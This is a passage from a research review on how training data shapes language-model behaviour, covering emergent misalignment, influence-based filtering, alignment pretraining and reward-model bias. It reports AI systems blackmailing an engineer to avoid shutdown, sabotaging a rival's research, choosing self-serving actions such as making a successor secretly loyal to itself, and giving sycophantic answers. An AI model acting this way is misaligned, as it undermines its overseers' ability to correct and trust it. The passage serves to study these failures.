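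To compute influence, they weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was above or below the average for the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore counted in opposite directions, and features common to both, such as being written in English, mostly cancelled out. They retrained twelve times on each filtered dataset, varying the initialisation and the order of the data.

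With all the career advice, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. The effect of removing a fifth of the examples depended on which ones the team removed:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful, according to the safety classifier WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. Removing low-influence examples of bad advice could make a model worse, apparently because they dilute the others. A model trained only on the low-influence examples still became misaligned. Training on just 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on which examples were used.

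When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten groups by predicted influence and trained a model on each, misalignment generally rose with influence, in the middle of the ranking as well as at the extremes. Part of this rise may reflect how well the model learned the narrow task from each group, since training on the least influential fifth also reduced the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

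Another experiment mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. But removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard did. So a classifier that is better at recognising bad data isn't necessarily better at choosing which examples to remove.

### What the influential examples have in common

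The difference between the most and least influential answers suggests an explanation. One of the most influential advises a future programmer to get "a certification in typewriting", and another tells someone with a career gap to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential answers are often merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

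Paulo and colleagues tested this impression by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence. But selecting examples by any of these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did, and the researchers say they can't convincingly explain what makes an example influential. Developers can therefore use influence scores to choose which examples to remove, but the scores don't provide a rule for what to avoid when writing new ones.

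The most influential examples also differ between models. All the tested models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, became misaligned after fine-tuning on the same data. For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the difference between models. Filtering with another model's scores still had some effect, but usually less than filtering with the model's own scores.

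Some attributions do transfer between models. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 ordinary fine-tuning examples by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They removed the top 20% and trained three models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack on the models' safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for OLMo. Removing more data did not always help, since Llama's rate went back up to 39% when 40% was removed. The researchers suggest that a general weakening of safeguards is easier to trace across models than the indirect link between narrow bad data and broad misalignment.

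### Features for villains and domination

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens representations of malicious characters that the model already has from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find those representations and trace them to web text.

One study fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on either good or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. It then used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in the good and bad versions of each model. Training on the harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards), sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant.

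To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team steered each model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it answered. Steering with one Gemma 3 feature, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Strengthening a feature for the assistant's role had the opposite effect in a Llama model misaligned by fine-tuning on medical advice, reducing misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

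Only about a fifth of the 126 selected features could cause misalignment. Features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened almost never did, so the effect is not a general result of disturbing the model. This is good causal evidence that some of the selected features can control misaligned behaviour.

The evidence about where the features came from is much weaker. Vetter and colleagues ran the models on a million web documents and found the documents that activated each feature most. Many were about villains, domination or abuse, and others had a mocking or cynical style. This link is only correlational, because a feature that represents villains will respond to stories about villains whether or not the model learned it from them. The documents also came from OLMo 3's pretraining data, because the data for the four models is not public.

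The team then tested whether the documents themselves could cause misalignment. They turned documents for three of the features into question-and-answer pairs, using GPT-4o-mini to clean up the human text while keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and in that run about a third of all answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead used the documents only as inspiration for new pairs, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and far fewer were incoherent. Under the same conditions, new pairs inspired by random documents made 4.0% of answers misaligned. The effect therefore depends on both the subject of the documents and something about how the text is written.

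That something could be the directness of text written to answer a question, or a property of model-generated text. The second possibility would matter for tracing values to a predecessor model, because the same ideas would then have a different effect depending on whether a person or a model wrote them.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that training data doesn't have to be model-generated to cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a Stack Exchange site, and the models became broadly misaligned. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment than the highest-voted ones. But even the highest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, which suggests that some of it came from the models losing their earlier safety training, not from learning anything bad.

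### Rewriting responses instead of deleting them

Deleting the examples that seem responsible often changes little, as Rosser and Lee found. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* whether this was because researchers chose the wrong examples or because of what they did with them.

They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Using influence functions with EK-FAC, they ranked the fine-tuning data of four models and selected 2.5% from each end of the list. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. Deleting and doubling had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses with ones that decline to answer worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each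 model declined to answer:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked examples rewritten | Bottom-ranked examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The formula predicts that the top-ranked examples encourage abstention and the bottom-ranked ones discourage it. Rewriting either group had more effect than rewriting random examples, so the ranking was useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

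Rewriting an example can change a model more than deleting it, because rewriting replaces the old response's effect with a new one instead of only removing it. Suppose an example's response reduces abstention by 1 unit, and a rewritten response would increase it by 5. Deleting the example would raise abstention by 1 unit, while rewriting it would raise abstention by 6. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the new responses, the examples that had discouraged abstention now encouraged it, and their scores changed the most.

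Rewriting a response also helps more when the original leaves room for improvement. The team tried selecting the prompts that the model most clearly represented as unanswerable, but rewriting the responses to these prompts made the model abstain only slightly more often, probably because many of the original responses already declined to answer. Using influence scores, the team found more prompts where a different response would teach the model something new.

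The approach also improved safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Rewriting the top-ranked examples raised the model's score on one set of harmful requests from 79.2% to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples gave 79.5%. Its score on XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

Luo and colleagues did not test rewriting on emergent misalignment. They expect it to suit behaviours with a clear opposite, such as refusing and complying, and the opposite of a broadly malicious character is less obvious. Unlike deletion, rewriting does not measure how much the original response contributed to the behaviour, because much of the effect comes from the new response. A large effect shows that the prompt is a good place to teach the model something new.

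## An experiment in which removing the attributed data changed little

Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually plant the bad data themselves. Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, wanted to know whether attribution could also find the source of ordinary behaviours that a model shows once it becomes an assistant, such as its political lean or the way it comforts people. They ranked SFT examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained. They expected this to work, but of the seven behaviours they tried, only refusal fell clearly more than when they removed random examples.

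### A small version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning

The experiment started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after midtraining and before SFT. Repeating the full SFT stage dozens of times would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a 1% sample of the SFT data for OLMo 3's reasoning version. The rank is the width of the adapter's thin matrices. The sample had about 25,000 examples, none longer than 8,192 tokens, and kept the full dataset's proportions of mathematics, code, chat and so on.

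They picked seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the midtrained one:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

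Each behaviour had its own test of 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

The experiment used four kinds of attribution method. In the simplest, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each training example and rated it from −5 to 5 for how strongly it might encourage the behaviour. The judge's instructions were to ignore the example's topic and look for indirect influence, such as too much deference or hedging.

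The second method was a probe. OLMo 3 32B wrote some answers that strongly showed the behaviour and some that strongly lacked it, and a logistic regression learned to tell them apart from their activations. If h(x) is the average activation for example x, μ is the average over the training examples, and w is the direction the regression found, scaled to length 1, then

probe score = w · (h(x) − μ)

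The third method adapted Xiao and Aranguri's comparison of activations to data that has no rejected responses. It runs the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning:

activation score = v · (h_after(x) − h_before(x))

Here v is the average change in activations on questions that bring out the behaviour, also scaled to length 1. The fourth method was EK-FAC.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples and trained a new adapter on the rest. They compared this adapter with one trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples.

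### Only refusal clearly fell

For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top 10% of examples had no more effect than removing a random 10%, whichever method chose them. Removing 25% had little more effect. Rosser and Lee also removed progressively more of the data that the judge linked to presenting both sides, and that behaviour declined no faster than when they removed data at random.

When the model was trained without the examples that the probe linked to ethical frameworks, it cited such frameworks less. This apparent success was misleading, because that training run had mostly failed to produce an assistant. The model's scores on all the other behaviours also resembled the midtrained model's.

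The most striking result is that the retrained model told users their feelings were valid just as often as before. Only about 50 of the examples, or roughly 0.2%, combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so the 2,500 removed examples could have included all of them. The judge might have missed some of the 50 because its instructions focused on deference and hedging. The probe is less likely to have missed them, because it was trained on answers written to score as highly as possible on validation.

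Bold text should have been easier still, since finding it requires no attribution method. Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, and the model used bold in as many of its answers as before. This finding is less secure than the others, because one reader of the post tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that deleting the asterisks from the right examples, not only the coding ones, did reduce bold text. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the midtrained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original test, possibly because the questions were different.

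Refusal may have been easier to filter because its likely source is small and distinct. In the full dataset that Ettinger and colleagues describe, three safety collections supply 89,642 of the 2.27 million examples, or about 4%. A 1% sample would contain roughly 900 of them, so a good ranking could place them all in the top 10%.

### A control with a known cause

These results could mean that the attribution methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model. GPT-4o judged 100 answers to each of eight questions.

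| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find the responsible data when it is a distinct half of the dataset. EK-FAC did much worse, and with 800 answers per model, its result is within sampling error of random removal. Oddly, EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method did, but reduced misalignment only about half as much.

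Paulo and colleagues had more success with EK-FAC on a similar mixture, perhaps because they averaged over twelve training runs or contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones.

The control is also an easier test than the main experiment because it removed half of the data. If it had removed only 10% of the mixture, even a perfect ranking would have left 4,800 of the 6,000 bad examples in place, which could easily be enough to misalign the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on a random 5% of their bad advice, about 300 examples, it became at least as misaligned as a model trained on all of it. Their dataset had no good advice to dilute the bad, but the result suggests that removing 10% might have failed in the control too.

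### Training on coding problems alone

Rosser and Lee then trained the midtrained model on just one kind of example, either coding problems or science and reasoning problems. With either kind, every behaviour except refusal still appeared, including leaning liberal and presenting both sides of an argument, although bold text and validating feelings were less prominent.

This helps explain why removal failed. Coding problems make up about 30% of the full dataset, so removing 25% of the examples could not have eliminated them all. If coding problems alone are enough to produce a liberal lean, even removing every political conversation from the data would not have eliminated it.

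Refusal again behaved differently. When Rosser and Lee started with the coding problems and added the quarter of the sample that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal, refusal returned, rising above its level in the model trained without the top 10%. Removing the attributed examples reduces refusal and adding them restores it, which is good evidence that they cause it.

### Behaviours taught and behaviours elicited

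Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the other behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint cues spread over nearly all the data, including the coding problems. Alternatively, the model may have learned one or more assistant characters with these behaviours by the end of midtraining, and fine-tuning may only elicit them by getting the model to act as an assistant more consistently. In that case, almost any assistant-like data would have the same effect.

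The coding-only runs fit both explanations, because a model that writes solutions to coding problems might leave traces of its other habits in them. Examining the midtrained model directly is more informative but difficult, because it often goes off topic. It gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the small fine-tuned model and 98% for the published reasoning model.

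To make the comparison fairer, Rosser and Lee began the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, counted only usable answers. These changes moved its scores towards the fine-tuned model's and closed the gap for some behaviours. A sizeable gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that were also weak or absent after training on code.

Rosser and Lee also took answers from the published reasoning model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and asked both models to continue. The results suggested that the midtrained model already had most of the behaviours. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusal, so Rosser and Lee think that fine-tuning taught these two. But the test may overstate what the midtrained model would do unaided, because the opening of each answer came from a model that had the behaviour and may have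 contained cues to what should come next.

Midtraining could plausibly have supplied an assistant character. Ettinger and colleagues report that the midtraining mix contains about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers and 8 billion tokens of reasoning traces, included to prepare the model for post-training. The 25,000 examples in the small SFT run contain at most about 200 million tokens. QwQ-32B, an earlier model, wrote some of the midtraining traces and many of the SFT responses, so it could have influenced both stages.

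But exposure during midtraining can't be the whole explanation. The midtraining mix includes instruction data from Tülu 3, an earlier project by the same institute, and OLMo 3's SFT data reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts. Midtraining therefore presumably included many refusals, yet training the midtrained model on code did not make it refuse more.

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the version of OLMo 3 from before midtraining. With four times as much fine-tuning, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model for the two behaviours they tested, especially for validating feelings at 10%. Training on a narrow kind of data also brought out less assistant-like behaviour than it had in the midtrained model. Both differences suggest that midtraining had supplied part of the character. But filtering still had a fairly weak effect, so either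 pretraining had also supplied part of the character or the model learned the behaviours from examples spread throughout the fine-tuning data.

Validating feelings is hard to fit into a simple division between the two explanations. Fine-tuning apparently taught the behaviour, yet removing the attributed data from the midtrained model's SFT set did not reduce it. Filtering a dataset seems to reduce a behaviour only if the behaviour comes from that dataset and depends on a small enough part of it.

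*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* gives a clearer example of a behaviour that training teaches diffusely. In the test, a model answers a factual question correctly and the user then objects. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after. Training on the pairs written by two Qwen models gave a rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. If any assistant-like data could bring out this behaviour, swapping the labels should not have mattered so much.

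None of the preference pairs shows a model giving in to a mistaken objection. The researchers used Xiao and Aranguri's method, which had worked well on OLMo 2, to choose which pairs to remove, but removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs was enough to produce the original level. OLMo 3 may therefore learn sycophancy from many pairs spread across the data, at least in DPO.

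### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of the answers from the effects of the prompts and the starting model. The team had already found that filtering worked poorly on Gemini's own SFT data. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, collected the original answers and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers.

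Two traits, doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test, depended strongly on the source of the answers. Both persisted when the model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when it trained on OLMo's original ones. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on the source of the answers but became weaker when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with OLMo's.

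The team then looked for smaller sets of prompts that mattered. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for only these prompts, and Gemini's for the rest, removed the confusion about dates, while using Gemini's answers for only these prompts was enough to cause it. But dropping them from the Gemini data had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, where the team used 540 prompts that had led one of the models to role-play.

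Google DeepMind suggests that when the most relevant examples are removed, related behaviour in the remaining ones compensates. A removal test is suitable when a few examples cause a behaviour, but not when any large enough subset would be sufficient. The same redundancy makes it hard to determine how much each source contributed. A removal test on the 734 prompts would have made Gemini's answers to them look almost irrelevant to anyone tracing a trait to an earlier model.

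As in Luo and colleagues' rewriting experiment, some of the effect of replacing answers may come from the new answers. The reverse test, which added Gemini's answers to otherwise unrelated data, is more direct evidence that Gemini's answers can cause the trait.

Removing whole examples may also be too crude. In experiments on subliminal learning, *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that filtering individual tokens worked much better than filtering whole examples.

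### How far the result applies

The small training run probably favours the explanation that fine-tuning elicits existing habits. A model can learn little from training a LoRA adapter on 1% of the data, so much of what changes is probably behaviour the model could almost produce already. The full SFT stage has about a hundred times as many examples and might teach some of the same behaviours more thoroughly. If so, filtering could have a larger effect there, unless the examples that teach those behaviours were still spread throughout the data.

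The choice of behaviours is another weakness. Rosser and Lee chose behaviours on which the fine-tuned model scored higher than the midtrained one, but the midtrained model scored lower partly because it failed to answer the question at all. For some of the seven behaviours, the SFT data may only have taught the model to answer. Even after fine-tuning, about half of the answers were unusable, and models that scored lower on the behaviours were often worse at acting as an assistant too. A drop in a behaviour could therefore mean that training had gone badly, as it did for ethical frameworks.

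The experiment is still good evidence that a habit need not depend on the examples that most resemble it. It is weaker evidence that the habits existed before fine-tuning, and Rosser and Lee say that confirming this would take further work. If they are right that behaviours such as the liberal lean existed before fine-tuning, a search for the source of those behaviours would have to cover the midtraining data and probably the pretraining data.

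## Pretraining text about AI and its effect on later behaviour

Rosser and Lee suspect that some of a model's habits exist before fine-tuning. If so, one way to look for their source is to change the pretraining data. This is affordable with small models. For *Alignment Pretraining*, the research group Geodesic Research pretrained several for about $35,000 each, changing little except the text about AI. Comparing the models shows the effect of that text without attribution scores.

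The worry behind the experiment is that a model learns how an AI is supposed to behave from stories and warnings about dangerous AI, and then behaves that way. Vetter and colleagues had found only a correlation between web documents about villains and features that can cause misaligned answers.

### Four versions of one corpus

All four main models had 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The baseline model used this data unchanged. For the second model, a keyword filter removed documents that named AI companies or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, which the team replaced with more of the remaining text. The third model's data included an extra 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, describing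 AI systems that behave badly, and the fourth model's included the same amount describing AI systems that behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always offers something that would help with many goals, such as survival or resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

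For each article question, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. They took the form of news reports, research papers, film plots and so on. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

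| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents that show good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The effect may still be fairly narrow. The team also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including about 880 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but this worked much less well. The team suggests that most of the text in the stories is about other things, or that a small model can't generalise from a friendly companion to a high-stakes decision. The documents that worked also hardly changed the model's scores on a standard personality test. The model may have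 learned what an AI does in this type of dilemma more than it developed a better character.

The amount of text was a poor predictor of its influence. Spreading 5.5 billion tokens about bad behaviour throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by only 6 points. Putting 500 million such tokens into a short extra stage at the end instead raised the rate to 73%.

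### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using OLMo 3's data. Before this, the model with good behaviour added was 36 points better than the baseline. Afterwards it was 22 to 29 points better, depending on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), so about 60% to 80% of the difference remained. The table gives the results for a prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

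The model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout training was the worst of the four before post-training but, unexpectedly, better than the baseline afterwards. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When the text came only late in training, the model remained worse than the baseline, at about 43%. A document can therefore make a pretrained model worse and the finished assistant better, which is a problem for any attribution method applied only to the pretrained model, as Grosse and colleagues' was.

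These results come from one training run per condition and a multiple-choice test, and the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice still made all four models broadly misaligned, so the added text did not protect them from emergent misalignment. OLMo 2 7B, trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time after its own post-training, so other differences in training can evidently matter as much as text about AI.

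OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes testing the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens about good behaviour, another on the same amount about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught all three to reason, with no safety training. On Geodesic's questions, their scores were in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On five of seven chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average.

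OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make AI safety more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. If so, part of the effect comes from the documents' subject rather than from how the AI in them behaves. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

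Anthropic has used the idea to explain a failure in its own models. In one fictional scenario, a Claude model with access to company emails learns that it will soon be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude why* (2026) gives two possible causes. Either post-training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second is largely responsible.

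*Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the blackmail test the model acts on its own with tools. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so post-training seemed to help only a little.

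A second piece of evidence comes from a test in which the model can sabotage a rival's cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that safety training had shaped the Claude character, and that outside this character the model reverted to what it had learned about AI behaviour in pretraining.

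They then tried to change those expectations by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document setting out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. After ordinary chat fine-tuning, this model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that misbehaved less at the start of reinforcement learning kept that advantage.

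Data other than stories also helped. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. A set of conversations totalling only 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. The most important step in producing this set was the last, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

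### A remedy is weak evidence of a cause

Anthropic made a stronger claim on X, where it wrote that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The experiments show that adding good stories reduces blackmail, but they don't show that bad stories about AI caused it.

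The model could have learned to blackmail from stories about people, such as an employee about to lose a job. Or it may have been following the logic of the plot, since blackmail seems a likely next step in a story that introduces both a threat and a compromising secret. Stories about well-behaved AI might suppress the behaviour in either case, so their success doesn't show that the blackmail came from stories about AI. The advice data, which is chat data of the kind used in post-training, worked at least as well as the stories. If a successful remedy revealed the origin of a behaviour, the advice data would point to post-training.

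The case against accidental rewards is better but incomplete. Misaligned behaviour fell during reinforcement learning even in the model without special data, so that training was not encouraging it, but the training covered only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Claude 4's full training also taught it to succeed at other tasks, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model could have learned from those to pursue a goal by any means. The result with different names is more helpful because it shows, without any change to the model's training, that the behaviour depends on which character the model is playing. It doesn't show where the other characters came from.

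Geodesic's filtered model is the closest thing to a direct test of Anthropic's claim. It chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline, by 14 percentage points before post-training and 6 afterwards. Text about AI seems to have contributed, but most of the misaligned choices remained without it. Some of those remaining choices may have been guesses by a small model, and the filter also removed a lot of neutral text about AI, so neither figure measures the share of misaligned choices due to stories about evil machines.

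### Reward models and their own pretraining

A language model's pretraining can also affect its successors indirectly, through the reward model that grades them. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's scores depend partly on which language model it was built from.

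Researchers took ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then checked how the models ranked words from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency (individual achievement, with words like "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "family"). The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "love" and the Llama version to forms of "freedom".

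Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models themselves. A standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model is that, for each possible answer y,

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β · reward of y)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. The formula also works in reverse. Given two models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second, which apart from a constant is proportional to the difference between their log-probabilities. Very rare tokens can produce huge differences that never affect what the models write, so the team weighted each difference by the token's average probability in the two models. For the question about the greatest thing, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of models they tried,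 from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

To see whether preference training removes the bias, the team trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off. About 100,000 pairs were needed to mostly close it. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and their gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

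The team started from versions of Llama and Gemma that their developers had already post-trained, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. But the purely pretrained versions had the same pattern in their word probabilities, so at least part of the difference existed before post-training.

A model that grades a successor can therefore pass on some effects of its own pretraining. In the formula, the successor's pretraining shapes the old probabilities and the grader's shapes the reward. Suppose the successor's pretraining makes "love" twice as likely as "freedom", but the grader's scores multiply the odds of "freedom" over "love" by four. After training, the successor would produce "freedom" twice as often as "love".

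It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Christian and colleagues mostly studied one-word answers and did not train another model on the biased scores. A grader's bias toward certain words may have little effect when it compares two long answers to a programming question. It is also unclear whether the finding extends to a chat model that grades by following written instructions, as Qwen3 did for OLMo 3's open-ended answers. But such a grader has had no preference training aimed at making its scores match people's, so there is no obvious reason to expect pretraining to affect its scores less.

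### When a predecessor controls only post-training

An earlier model that only writes fine-tuning examples or grades answers is shaping a model that already has leanings. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) measured how much those leanings matter in an invented task where the model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers. The dispatchers in one version of the documents follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crews who have had the least, while those in the other version choose the cheapest crew.

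Both copies then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the price always pointed to the same crew. When Baines and colleagues tested the models on cases where the two conflicted, the same post-training had produced opposite behaviour: the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Sun and colleagues measured OLMo 3's values stage by stage, but they could not have seen such an effect because they followed a single pretrained model.

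The leanings were also easy to override. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite principle. The first copy then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the first copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so testing it only with questions about its values would have missed the change. The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of post-training. With another model, they raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned through reinforcement learning without reasoning first. Most of these results come from a single run. A real value such as honesty, which appears throughout pretraining, may also be harder to override than a fictional charter.

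A predecessor's influence on a successor's values depends much more on whether its data distinguishes between the options that pretraining left open than on how much data it supplies. If it had written only the 164 replacement examples, it would have largely determined which principle the successor followed, whereas writing the original 8,192 would have taught the successor the whole task without determining the principle.

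The same predecessor data can also affect different pretrained models differently. Anthropic found that fine-tuning on good behaviour reduced misaligned actions more if the model had first been trained on documents about its specification, at every amount of fine-tuning data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. An estimate of what a predecessor contributed through post-training therefore applies only to the pretrained model used to measure it. To compare two predecessors, a developer would have to start both successors from the same pretrained model.

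## Traits passed on by a teacher model's unrelated outputs

If a teacher and a student model start from the same pretrained model, the student can pick up the teacher's traits by training on outputs that have nothing to do with those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

### Owls in number sequences

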